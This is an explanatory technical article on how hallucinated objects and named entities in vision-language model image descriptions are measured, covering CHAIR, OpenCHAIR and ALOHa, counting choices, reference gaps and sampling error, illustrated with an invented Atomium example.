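# Measuring hallucinated entities in generated image descriptions: metric design, annotation and the problem of coverage

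## What is counted: mentions, references and rates

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image, usually with some text, and produces text about it. In the common design, an image encoder turns the image into numbers, a small connecting network converts those numbers into input for a large language model, and the language model writes the answer one word fragment (a "token") at a time. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this design and a rarer one, in which patches of the image go into the language model without a separate encoder. One basic task for these models is to write a description of an image, also called a caption, which can run from one sentence to several paragraphs.

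Generated descriptions still often name things that are not in the image, an error researchers call hallucination. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, ran the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a widely used image dataset with human captions and labels for 80 object types. The standard scoring script found at least one hallucinated object in 57.8 percent of the descriptions, but classed 9.5 percent of the object mentions as hallucinated. The first rate is about six times the second because a single hallucinated mention is enough to count the whole description.

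### A sample description

An invented case makes the vocabulary concrete. A photograph shows the Atomium, a structure of nine linked steel spheres that stands in Brussels. In front of it are a bench, a ticket booth and a row of trees. There is no dog. Far back, in the shade, is a two-wheeled shape too small to make out. A model writes:

> This is the Atomium in Antwerp on a clear day. In front of it are a bench, a dog and, further back, possibly a scooter.

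A mention is one place in a description where an object or entity is named. This description has five: Atomium, Antwerp, bench, dog and scooter. The first two are named entities, meaning particular places, people, buildings or organisations, and the other three are kinds of object. A hallucinated entity is one that the description presents without support as in the image, or as identified from it, such as the dog and Antwerp here.

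Catching those two errors takes different knowledge. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see that there is no dog. To catch the wrong city, the checker has to recognise the building with nine steel spheres and know that it stands in Brussels, unless a street sign in the shot shows the location. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) similarly distinguishes faithfulness errors, which conflict with the image, from factuality errors, which conflict with established knowledge about the world.

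This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, collected 20,000 answers about images and had three people mark the errors in each. Their scheme separates "invention" (the thing is absent) from "mischaracterization" (the thing is present but wrongly described), and annotators often disagreed with the expected label on this pair. The guidelines also allow annotators to use outside knowledge. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but "This is a street in Paris" passes if the background shows the Eiffel Tower, which annotators must already know is in Paris.

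False names are a large part of what goes wrong when a question turns on a particular entity. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, gave four recent models 1,257 questions about entities that the question identified only through a picture. On average, 76.3 percent of the wrong answers came from taking the entity for a different one. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models got 84.9 percent of those cases right. In one of their examples the model notices a large white domed stadium on a brick campus and concludes that the campus is the University of Northern Iowa. The dome is really there. It is the Carrier Dome, and the campus is Syracuse University. A checker with a list of visible objects would pass "stadium" and have no way to test "Northern Iowa". (These are question-answering errors, which a language model sorted, so the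 76.3 percent does not carry over to free descriptions.)

### The four steps of a metric

Every metric for hallucinated entities must extract mentions from the text, normalise them to a common vocabulary, compare them with a reference, and aggregate the results into a rate. Errors can occur at each step, and those from the first two look the same as hallucinations in the final rate.

Extraction goes wrong when a description names something without claiming that it is present. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an empty park described as "a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon". CHAIR, the 2018 word-matching metric behind the standard script, counts "people" as hallucinated. Wang and Lai found that the script counted the dog in "no dog".

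Normalisation maps different words for a thing onto one label, so "player" becomes "person", but it must not turn "hot dog" into "dog". Wang and Lai list failures at this step too, where the script maps the colour orange to the fruit and reduces "seated" to "seat". In the sample, "scooter" might mean a small motorcycle or a child's toy, and the label the checker looks for depends on which meaning is chosen.

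The script counted 440 hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B, and Wang and Lai attribute 127 of them to such miscounts, compared with 9 of 431 for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then applied their own method for blocking doubtful objects as the model writes. At the method's strictest setting, the script still counted 137 hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B, of which 123 were miscounts. As a system improves, miscounts can therefore make up a growing share of its counted hallucinations.

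The comparison step checks a description against a reference, which can be object labels, human captions, or a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts about entities). For some metrics, a person instead checks the description against the image, or a judge (a language or vision-language model) classifies each mention as supported or unsupported.

The two figures at the start differ because they are aggregated differently. Two of the sample's five mentions are hallucinated, so the per-mention rate is 40 percent. The sample is a single description and it contains an error, so the per-description rate is 100 percent. If the model also writes a second description with four mentions, all correct, the per-mention rate falls to two in nine (22 percent) and the per-description rate to 50 percent. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), which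 introduced CHAIR, opens with a caption about a woman, a phone and a non-existent bench that scores 0.33 per mention and 1.00 per description.

The choice of rate can reverse a ranking. In Wang and Lai's results, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a lower hallucination rate than Qwen3-VL-8B per description (50.0 against 57.8 percent) but a higher one per mention (14.0 against 9.5 percent). Length probably explains much of the reversal. Qwen3-VL-8B averages 402 tokens per description and LLaVA-1.5-7B averages 118, and a longer text has more chances to contain at least one error.

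A third way to count is to take each object once, however often the description names it. A bench named four times then counts as one object instead of four mentions. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) found that 57 to 65 percent of object mentions repeated a type of object the description had already named. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hallucination rate was 14.39 percent with repeats and 26.4 percent without them. The rate is lower with repeats because descriptions repeat real objects more often than invented ones, which adds correct mentions to the denominator. Wang and Lai's counts, which take each object once per image, work out to nearly the same rate for two models, 25.9 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 26.6 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B.

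### Three verdicts, and what silence means

The evidence can support a mention, contradict it, or leave it undetermined. The photograph supports "Atomium" and "bench" and contradicts "dog". It also contradicts "Antwerp", given that the Atomium is in Brussels. It leaves the scooter undetermined.

Researchers disagree on how to treat that last verdict. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had annotators label sentences from machine-written descriptions as correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" covers objects too small to recognise and things a picture cannot show, such as smell or wind, and the benchmark does not score these sentences. Excluding the scooter in the same way leaves two errors in four mentions, or 50 percent.

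Mickus and colleagues have no such category and treat factual claims that the image cannot verify as hallucinations. Their position on hedges is less clear. In the paper they call expressions of uncertainty desirable and say not to mark them, but their guidelines tell annotators to leave the hedging phrase alone and check the claim it qualifies. Under the guidelines the scooter probably counts as an error, which makes the description's rate 60 percent. If the scooter goes unmarked because of the hedge, the rate is 40 percent.

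The problem gets worse when the checker has a written reference instead of the picture, because a reference can omit things that are true. Database researchers have two standard ways to treat omissions. The closed-world assumption counts anything missing from the record as false, while the open-world assumption counts it as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small record of Marie Curie that lists only Polish citizenship. Asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world system answers "no" and an open-world system returns "unknown". The "no" happens to be correct, but the closed-world system would also wrongly deny that Curie was a French citizen.

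A closed-world assumption is reasonable for a company's list of its own employees but not for a general record of the world. Under a strict open-world assumption, the answer to a query can never be "no". Razniewski and colleagues therefore describe partial versions, which treat some parts of a record as complete. For example, if a record gives a person's birthplace, it is safe to reject any other, since people have only one.

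Suppose the reference for the Atomium photograph reads "Atomium, Brussels, ticket booth, trees", because its writer overlooked the bench. The table compares the verdicts from the photograph with those from this reference. The open-world column includes the partial rule that a building stands in only one city.

| Mention | From the photograph | From the reference, closed world | From the reference, open world |
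|---|---|---|---|
| Atomium | supported | supported | supported |
| Antwerp | contradicted | false | contradicted |
| bench | supported | false | undetermined |
| dog | contradicted | false | undetermined |
| scooter | undetermined | false | undetermined |
| Hallucinated | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The true score is half the closed-world score and double the open-world score. The bench in the third column is a wrong flag, which is a correct mention that the metric counts as hallucinated.

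Metric designers often choose a closed world without using the term. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of video with sound, instructs its judge to count a statement that the reference contradicts as "not covered", the same result as for a statement that the reference omits. The image dataset LVIS instead uses a partly closed world, closed only where annotators have checked. It has more than 1,000 object types, and Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, recognized that they could not label every image completely and that a system naming a correct but unlabelled object "will be unfairly penalized". For each type, they therefore fixed one set of images in which annotators had looked for every instance and another in which annotators had confirmed that there was none. If a system reports the object in any other image, the evaluation ignores it. This method depends on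 people confirming absences as well as presences.

### Precision, recall and the two meanings of "coverage"

Precision is the share of mentions that are correct. Recall is the share of the things in the image that the description mentions. In the sample description, two of the five mentions are supported, so its precision is 40 percent. The photograph shows four things that a viewer can identify, and the description mentions two of them, so its recall is 50 percent. Precision is often computed as one minus the hallucination rate, which is correct only if no mention is left undetermined.

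A model can raise precision by writing less. The description "This is the Atomium." has perfect precision but a recall of 25 percent. Lee examined this effect in four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that their developers had trained on pairs of better and worse answers, a standard way to reduce hallucination. All four hallucinated less than the original model and named fewer types of object. Lee then made the original model stop writing earlier to match the recall of each trained version. For three of the four, stopping early reproduced 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in the per-mention rate. On the main test set, none of the four showed a significant gain in F1, which combines precision and recall.

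Whether lost recall is acceptable depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people differed on whether they wanted a description to be complete or correct. But researchers cannot infer hallucination from recall, or vice versa. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) warns about an existing judge that takes an object known to be in the image and checks whether the description mentions it. A "no" means an omission, so using the result as a hallucination score would favour wordy models, which name more objects, whether or not they are in the image.

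"Coverage" is also ambiguous, because the literature uses it in two senses. The first is how much of the image the description captures. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) uses it this way, as another name for recall, which is correct objects divided by all objects in the image. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) use the same sense but test it by checking whether someone with only the description could answer questions about the picture. The *OmniCapBench* judge uses the second sense and scores how much of the description the reference covers. Razniewski and colleagues note that writers on knowledge bases use "coverage", "completeness" and "recall" loosely for how much of the truth a record holds.

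"Caption recall" is a safer name for the first sense. The second sense, reference coverage, is the share of correct mentions that the reference can confirm, and the gap rate is one minus that share. In the Atomium case, the correct mentions are "Atomium" and "bench", and the reference confirms only "Atomium", so reference coverage and the gap rate are both 50 percent. Caption recall is also 50 percent, but this is a coincidence, because caption recall describes the model's text, while reference coverage also depends on the record.

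### Absolute and relative reductions

Papers on reducing hallucination compare a baseline with a changed system. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the baseline rate. If a new version of the model drops the dog from the sample and leaves the rest alone, the per-mention rate falls from two in five (40 percent) to one in four (25 percent), an absolute reduction of 15 points and a relative reduction of 37.5 percent. The per-description rate does not change, because the sample still contains a hallucinated entity, Antwerp.

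In real results, the per-description rate can also fall much more than the per-mention rate. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (2026) reports that its method, Active-Look, lowered the per-description rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 53.0 to 15.0 percent, a relative reduction of 72 percent. The per-mention rate fell only from 18.4 to 15.8 percent, a relative reduction of 14 percent. The two rates after the change are a little strange together, because all the hallucinated mentions are in 15.0 percent of the descriptions, yet they make up 15.8 percent of all mentions. Even if every mention in those descriptions were wrong, the descriptions would contain slightly more than their share of all mentions. If half were wrong, they would contain about 32 percent of all mentions, roughly twice their share. That is possible if the faulty descriptions are much longer than the rest, but the raw counts would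 be worth seeing before anyone relied on either percentage.

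## Counting against a fixed list of objects: CHAIR

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018 for single-sentence captions, and papers on reducing hallucination still report it in 2026. A script compares the words of a caption with objects that annotators have already recorded for the image, so the metric is cheap and repeatable and needs no human rater or judge model. However, any fault in the word matching or the annotations directly affects the score.

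### The procedure

The metric covers the 80 object types for which MSCOCO has segmentation labels, which are outlines that annotators drew around objects and tagged with a type. The script works in four steps:

1. It splits the caption into words and makes each word singular, so "dogs" becomes "dog".
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms and replaces it with the matching MSCOCO type. A word with no entry drops out.
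3. It builds a reference for the image from two sources: the types in the segmentation labels, and the types named in the five captions that people wrote for the image. To find the second set, it applies the first two steps to those captions.
4. It marks as hallucinated any type in the generated caption that neither source contains.

The script then computes two rates:

> CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
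>
> CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

CHAIRi ("i" for instance) is a rate per object mention, and CHAIRs ("s" for sentence) is a rate per description. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that CHAIRi equals one minus precision, where precision is calculated only over the listed object types. They add that a system could get a perfect score by naming one real object in the whole test set and answering "a natural scene" for every other image.

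In the invented description of the Atomium, "Atomium" and "Antwerp" have no entry in the list, so CHAIR leaves them out of both the numerator and the denominator. "Bench" and "dog" are MSCOCO types. Suppose the reference contains the bench but no dog or motorcycle. If the synonym list maps "scooter" to "motorcycle", CHAIR counts two hallucinated objects out of three (67 percent). If the list has no entry for "scooter", it counts one out of two (50 percent). The wrong city doesn't affect the score in either case, and a model could misname every landmark in a collection of travel photographs without changing its score.

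Rohrbach and colleagues combined MSCOCO's segmentation labels with its human-written captions because each source partly fills gaps in the other. Annotators outlined only tables that fit the category "dining table", but people who write captions also say "table" when they mean a coffee table or a side table. With the segmentation labels alone, the metric would wrongly flag a model's use of "table" for a coffee table as a hallucination. Captions alone would also be inadequate, because people leave out much of what they see. A chair in the corner may appear in none of the five captions, even though an annotator outlined it.

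Either source alone gave higher hallucination rates, which Rohrbach and colleagues call "practically incorrect", though they print no figures for the difference. Joining the sources can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, because adding entries to a reference can turn flags into matches but cannot do the reverse. The lower rate therefore does not prove that the joined reference is more accurate. The case for it rests on examples like the tables, which also show a drawback. Once a human caption mentions a coffee table, "dining table" enters the reference, and CHAIR will not flag a model that invents a dining table in that room.

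### What the 2018 study found

The systems that Rohrbach and colleagues tested were small by present standards and wrote captions of about nine words. On the usual MSCOCO test split, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of each system's captions contained a hallucinated object, and between 5.4 and 12.9 percent of all object mentions were hallucinated.

Developers at the time judged captions mainly by their similarity to human ones, often with a score called CIDEr. Some also trained their systems a second way, by rewarding captions with a high CIDEr score. The study compared both versions of five systems:

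| System | CIDEr, standard training | CIDEr, trained to maximise it | Captions with a hallucinated object, standard training | Captions with a hallucinated object, trained to maximise CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

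CIDEr scores improved for all five, but the hallucination rate rose for three, stayed level for one and fell for one. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises wrong objects too lightly. To examine this, they blocked TopDown from naming any MSCOCO object that was absent from the image. In one example, the unblocked system described a non-existent cat on a bed and scored 69.7 on CIDEr, while the blocked system described the bed, a blanket and a pillow and scored 52.5.

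Blocking a hallucinated word also changed the words after it in 47.3 percent of cases. One hallucinated object sometimes led to another, such as a dog followed by a frisbee.

"Dining table" was the most frequently hallucinated object for every system but one. Rohrbach and colleagues attribute this to language habits, since phrases like "sitting at" and "on top of" tend to be followed by "table". This is plausible, but they had just shown that the reference is unreliable for the word "table". A side table that no annotator outlined and no caption writer mentioned would also count as a hallucination, and the paper does not separate such cases from tables that the system invented.

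Rohrbach and colleagues also compared CHAIR with human preferences. They had three crowd workers rate each caption from five systems for 500 test images, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each image, they correlated the average ratings of the five captions with the automatic scores, then averaged the correlations over all images. CIDEr alone reached 0.282, and adding one minus CHAIRs raised the correlation to 0.321. The same addition raised the correlation for two other similarity scores, METEOR (from 0.269 to 0.299) and SPICE (from 0.248 to 0.277).

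These gains are small but all in the same direction, and they support the claim that CHAIR adds information the similarity scores lack. They provide little evidence about how accurately CHAIR flags objects, because the workers rated captions for overall preference and did not mark which objects were missing from the image.

### Where the matching goes wrong

CHAIR misses several kinds of error. The largest group is errors about anything outside the 80 MSCOCO object types, such as trees, ticket booths, and the names of people and places. CHAIR also misses confusions within a type. MSCOCO has a single type for birds, and the synonym list maps both "goose" and "duck" to "bird", so a caption that calls a goose a duck counts as correct.

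It is hard to say how many errors this second gap hides. Kaul and colleagues examined 71 wrongly named objects in descriptions by six models and found that two were confusions with something similar in the picture and the other 69 were inventions. But they used the same 80 types, so their sample could not have included a goose mistaken for a duck.

CHAIR also misses counting errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* describes an image with one person on the left, where the caption adds another on the right. Both mentions pass because "person" is in the reference. Although the "i" in CHAIRi stands for "instance", the metric checks only whether an object type is present, not how many there are. It also can't check colours, actions or positions.

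Other failures produce wrong flags, as when the script takes the colour orange for the fruit. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* found in a manual check that Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B often triggered this error, and it removed "orange" from its main analysis. Text inside the picture can cause a similar error. If a caption reports that a shirt carries the words "cat in the house", the script looks for a cat.

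CHAIR also wrongly flags hypothetical people, like those in the empty park. Kaul and colleagues show a description of a fruit shop that calls the display appealing to "customers" and inviting to "shoppers". CHAIR mapped both words to "person" and counted a hallucination. A nine-word caption has little room for such remarks, but current models write descriptions about ten times as long, by Kaul and colleagues' estimate.

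An incomplete reference adds wrong flags even where the matching works. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, show a photograph of a man in an orange shirt cooking noodles. The reference had two entries, "person" and "orange". The model correctly mentioned a stove and two bottles, and the metric flagged both types. The entry "orange" probably came from a human caption that mentioned the shirt. If so, it would also excuse a model that put an invented orange on the counter. (Errors in the MSCOCO labels themselves are a separate problem, with a literature of its own.)

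Kaul and colleagues tried to put a number on all this. They compared CHAIR with their own metric, which has language models read the description and answer whether it implies that an object is present. The two metrics agreed on 69.7 percent of the responses. The researchers then checked a sample by hand. Where the metrics agreed, 4 of 157 judgements were wrong (2.5 percent). Where they disagreed, 111 of CHAIR's 477 judgements were wrong (23.3 percent). Weighting the two error rates by the share of responses gives

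> 0.697 × 2.5% + 0.303 × 23.3% = 8.8%

for CHAIR, against 4.3 percent for their own metric. The estimate for CHAIR is probably a little low. Responses on which the metrics disagreed contained more judgements each, and weighting by judgements instead of responses gives about 11 percent. The hand check covered 165 responses from 11 models, most of them from 2023, so it is a rough guide to the error rate on newer ones. OpenCHAIR, ALOHa and VALOR-EVAL are later attempts to loosen the fixed list or the literal matching.

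Chen and Li also object that a model can improve its score by repeating itself. They trained two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs of better and worse answers, one with a penalty for relying on text alone and one without. On Object HalBench, which reports both CHAIR rates, the version without the penalty scored better, with a hallucinated object in 11.0 percent of responses against 12.3 percent. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 judges the answers, it scored much worse, with hallucinations in 66 percent of responses against 43 percent. Chen and Li attribute the CHAIR result to models that keep mentioning a few obvious objects.

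Repeating real objects lowers the per-mention rate, as in Lee's counts, but it does not directly change the per-response rate, because the response still contains the hallucinations. Repetition could lower the per-response rate only indirectly, by using up space in which the model might have named something new. Chen and Li do not report how often each version repeated itself, so their explanation of the 11.0 and 12.3 percent figures remains a guess.

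### One name, several protocols

Two papers can report CHAIR for the same model but measure different things. The most visible difference is the number of images. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 MSCOCO images, the same number as Wang and Lai. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* uses 5,000.

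The unit that CHAIRs counts has also changed. In 2018 it was a one-sentence caption, but researchers now apply the same formula to descriptions of several sentences or paragraphs. Comparing the 8.4 percent for TopDown with the 50.0 percent that Wang and Lai found for LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore does not show that models have got worse.

Length matters even more because hallucinations are more common towards the end of a description. In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) split long responses into successive pieces, scored each piece with CHAIR on 5,000 images, and found that the scores rose from piece to piece. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* found that a word's position alone was a good detector of hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a randomly chosen hallucinated object came later in its description than a randomly chosen real one about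 83 percent of the time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 74 percent.

Researchers normally set a limit on how many tokens the model may write, and a low limit cuts off the part of the text with the most errors. Chen and Li measured the effect of length on AMBER, a benchmark with its own images and object lists. They used two trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and recorded the share of responses with a hallucination at several output lengths:

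| Output length in tokens | Preference training | Preference training with language penalty | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.8% | 6.6% | 3% |
| 64 | 12.8% | 11.7% | 9% |
| 128 | 24.6% | 19.4% | 21% |
| 256 | 26.2% | 20.7% | 21% |

The first version's rate doubles between 64 and 256 tokens, although the model is the same, and the apparent benefit of the penalty more than doubles. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* allows 512 tokens, so its baseline will probably be very different from that of a paper that stops the same model at 64 tokens on the same images. Baselines and reductions are comparable only if the token limits match.

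A model's decoding method can also change its score. In the 2018 study, the CIDEr-trained version of Att2In hallucinated in 12.2 percent of captions when it kept five candidate sentences during decoding, and in 10.8 percent when it kept only one. Systems with standard training hallucinated less often with five candidates than with one.

Scores labelled CHAIR do not always measure the same quantity. Chen and Li's main results give unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B a score of 8.5 on AMBER and 53.6 on Object HalBench, both under the heading CHAIRs. The AMBER results also include a separate column for the share of responses with a hallucination, where the model scores 39.1 percent, so the 8.5 must be some other quantity. Its size suggests a per-mention rate. The sixfold gap between the two scores therefore should not be read as a difference in difficulty. Chen and Li do call the AMBER metric a "variant"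 of CHAIR in their appendix. Object HalBench also differs from the original procedure, since it uses GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract the objects from the text.

Yin and colleagues describe CHAIRi as the "image level" rate, but in the original definition it is the rate per object. With one description per image, an image-level rate would be the same as CHAIRs. In their introduction, they credit their method with "reducing 20.2% hallucinations on CHAIR", which could mean 20.2 percentage points or 20.2 percent of the baseline. If the baseline were 50 percent, the rate would fall to about 30 percent under the first reading and about 40 percent under the second.

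The same counts can give two values of CHAIRi, depending on how they are combined. The 2018 formula pools all mentions in the test set, but Kaul and colleagues report that published scores are typically the mean of the rates for individual images. Suppose one description has 1 hallucinated object out of 2 and another has none out of 8. Pooling gives 1 in 10, or 10 percent, while the mean of 50 and 0 percent is 25 percent. Counting or ignoring repeated mentions makes a difference of similar size, as Lee's two rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B show.

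### Sampling error on 500 images

Even with identical protocols, a score from 500 images carries some chance variation. Each description either contains a hallucinated object or does not, so the standard error of the per-description rate is

> √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the rate and n the number of descriptions. For a rate of 50 percent on 500 descriptions this is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 45.6 to 54.4 percent. With 5,000 images the standard error falls to 0.7 points.

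Sampling variation is enough to explain much of the disagreement between published baselines. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B has a per-description rate of 50.0 percent in Wang and Lai's paper and 53.0 percent in the paper on Active-Look. Chen and Li give 53.6 percent in one table and 54.7 percent in another. For two independent samples of 500 images, the standard error of the difference between such rates is about 3.2 points, so sampling variation could account for the whole spread. The protocols probably differ too, but it is impossible to tell from these four rates alone.

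The same limit applies to small improvements. One of Chen and Li's methods, which they apply at an earlier stage of training, lowered the Object HalBench rate from 54.7 to 52.2 percent, a drop of about one standard error of the 500-image baseline. They call the gains modest, and they turned to human annotators, who found 155 errors in the original model's descriptions of 100 images and 121 in the new model's. The annotators also marked wrong attributes, numbers, actions and relations, most of which an object list cannot detect, so the method may have helped in ways that CHAIR does not measure.

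A comparison can be more precise than these figures suggest when both systems describe the same images. Its precision then depends on how many descriptions changed from faulty to clean and how many went the other way. If the rate of faulty descriptions drops from 50 to 46 percent on 500 images, the net gain is 20 clean descriptions. If 40 improved and 20 got worse, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and the drop is unlikely to be chance. If 120 improved and 100 got worse, the standard error is about 3 points, and the same drop could easily be chance. The overall rates are identical in both cases, so a reader needs the counts of changed descriptions to tell them apart.

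Tuning can turn this noise into an apparent gain. Yin and colleagues set their method's three parameters by grid search, and the ranges they list allow 726 combinations. A search that large has to use different images from the final test. If it uses the same 500, part of the top score will come from luck, because the best of several hundred noisy results tends to look better than it is.

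## Matching without a fixed list: OpenCHAIR and ALOHa

OpenCHAIR (2023) and ALOHa (2024) use language models in place of CHAIR's fixed list of objects and synonyms. Both can check objects outside that list, such as a guitar or a dragon, but unlike judges that are given the image, they still depend on a written reference.

### OpenCHAIR

An open vocabulary is only useful if the test images contain unusual objects and a record of what those objects are. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, produced both by machine:

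1. They gave Llama 2, an open language model, captions from MSCOCO and had it rewrite them with different objects.
2. They kept the captions that contained a rare object and used them as examples for a second round, which produced 5,000 new captions.
3. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew one picture for each caption.
4. They looked through the pairs and removed about 3 percent for poor quality or a poor match.

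The OpenCHAIR benchmark has about 5,000 images with 2,400 object types, including corkscrews, pearls and wheelchairs. More than half of the types appear at most three times.

To score a captioning model, researchers run it on these images and use a parser to pick out the concrete nouns in each description. For each noun, Llama 2 receives the source caption and a question: does the image contain this object? It never sees the image. It can answer yes, no or unsure, and each "no" counts as a hallucination:

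> OpenCHAIR rate = "no" answers ÷ ("no" answers + "yes" answers)

In one of the paper's examples, the source caption describes a child playing the drums, and the model describes a man playing the guitar. OpenCHAIR counts two hallucinations, while CHAIR counts none because its list maps both "man" and "child" to "person" and has no entry for "guitar".

A fix can also improve the CHAIR rate without improving the OpenCHAIR rate. TLC-A, an earlier method, steers a model away from MSCOCO object words when its confidence in them is low. It lowered the per-mention CHAIR rate of the captioning model BLIP-2 by about a quarter, from 1.7 to 1.3 percent, but the OpenCHAIR rate stayed at 17.0 percent. With BLIP-Large, CHAIR fell from 2.3 to 1.9 percent and OpenCHAIR stayed at 19.2 percent.

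### How often the flags are right

Ben-Kish and colleagues checked 428 objects by hand for each of four captioning models, once for OpenCHAIR and once for CHAIR. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of present objects that the metric passes and the share of absent objects that it flags. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most of the objects are present, so a metric that never flagged anything would score well.

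For BLIP-2, the main results table reports a balanced accuracy of 0.945 for OpenCHAIR and 0.844 for CHAIR. The counts in the appendix give those values for BLIP-Large, and 0.944 and 0.774 for BLIP-2, so two columns in the main table are probably swapped. OpenCHAIR scores higher either way, but a single detection could change CHAIR's BLIP-2 score considerably. The sample contained only nine hallucinated objects, of which CHAIR detected five, and detecting one more would have raised its balanced accuracy from 0.774 to 0.830.

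Balanced accuracy also hides a weakness of OpenCHAIR, which shows up in the raw counts:

| Captioning model | Objects flagged, of 428 | Flagged but present | Hallucination rate by OpenCHAIR | Hallucination rate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 75 | 44 | 17.5% | 7.2% |
| OFA-Large | 91 | 45 | 21.3% | 11.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 96 | 42 | 22.4% | 12.6% |
| GIT-Base | 102 | 36 | 23.8% | 15.7% |

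Nearly half of all the flags were wrong. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because a picture can contain things its source caption omits. An image generator given the caption "a dragon running near a castle" has to fill the rest of the frame, perhaps with clouds and a path. If a captioning model then mentions the path, Llama 2 answers "no" because the source caption doesn't include one. Some of the wrong flags may be the judge's own mistakes, but the paper doesn't separate these from the ones caused by incomplete captions.

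Both rates put the four models in the same order, so OpenCHAIR can still rank them, but it shrinks the differences between them. GIT-Base's hallucination rate is 2.2 times BLIP-Large's when measured by hand, but only 1.4 times when measured by OpenCHAIR.

The choice of judge also affects the results. Ben-Kish and colleagues also trained the captioning models to hallucinate less, and measured the improvement with two judges. For BLIP-2, the reported reduction was 4.3 percent with Llama 2 70B and 2.7 percent with Llama 3 8B. They describe the trends as similar, which is fair for the other models but overstates the agreement for BLIP-2.

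### Unsure answers and the denominator

The formula excludes objects for which the judge answers neither yes nor no. These made up under 2 percent of objects in the original study, so excluding them hardly affected the rate. *AdaIAT* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) later kept this rule. It sorts objects into real, hallucinated and uncertain, then divides the number of hallucinated objects by the combined number of real and hallucinated ones.

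As with the scooter in the Atomium description, other choices are possible. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training captioning models, treats ambiguous claims as not hallucinated. Its judge can also check the image, so it doesn't penalise a true claim just because it's missing from the human reference.

Leaving uncertain objects out of the denominator can make a system appear to hallucinate less than it does. Suppose a baseline names 70 real and 30 hallucinated objects, a rate of 30 percent. A changed system names the same 70 real objects and also hallucinates 30, but describes 10 of them so vaguely that the judge can't decide whether they are in the image. Its rate is 20 in 90, or 22.2 percent. Reporting the number of uncertain objects for each system would reveal this.

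Zhong and colleagues report that their method lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 29.2 to 25.2 percent on 2,000 OpenCHAIR images, a relative reduction of 14 percent. On MSCOCO photographs, it lowered the per-mention CHAIR rate from 13.3 to 8.3 percent, a relative reduction of 38 percent. They had set the method's internal thresholds using MSCOCO images, so it may simply work better there. Gaps in the source captions could also explain part of the difference, because real objects wrongly flagged as hallucinations stay in the count however much a model improves.

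### ALOHa

*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) keeps real photographs and human captions but changes how the words are compared. GPT-3.5 first lists the visible objects in a description, with any adjectives attached, and does the same for the human captions. The reference list combines the objects from the human captions with those an object detector finds in the image. In a manual check, GPT-3.5 found 98.6 percent of the objects in the text, and 3.0 percent of the objects it listed were not in the text.

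ALOHa next adjusts the two lists so that a description loses points for unsupported detail but not for being general. If a human caption mentions a white shirt, ALOHa also adds "shirt" to the reference list. A description with "shirt" then matches perfectly, while one with "purple shirt" does not.

ALOHa prompts GPT-3.5 to write "(possibly)" after any object the description mentions with uncertainty, then drops those objects from the description's list. When a description offers alternatives, such as "fork or knife", ALOHa tries each one and keeps the better match. A description that says "chair or table" therefore passes if either object fits, whereas CHAIR checks both words and may flag one.

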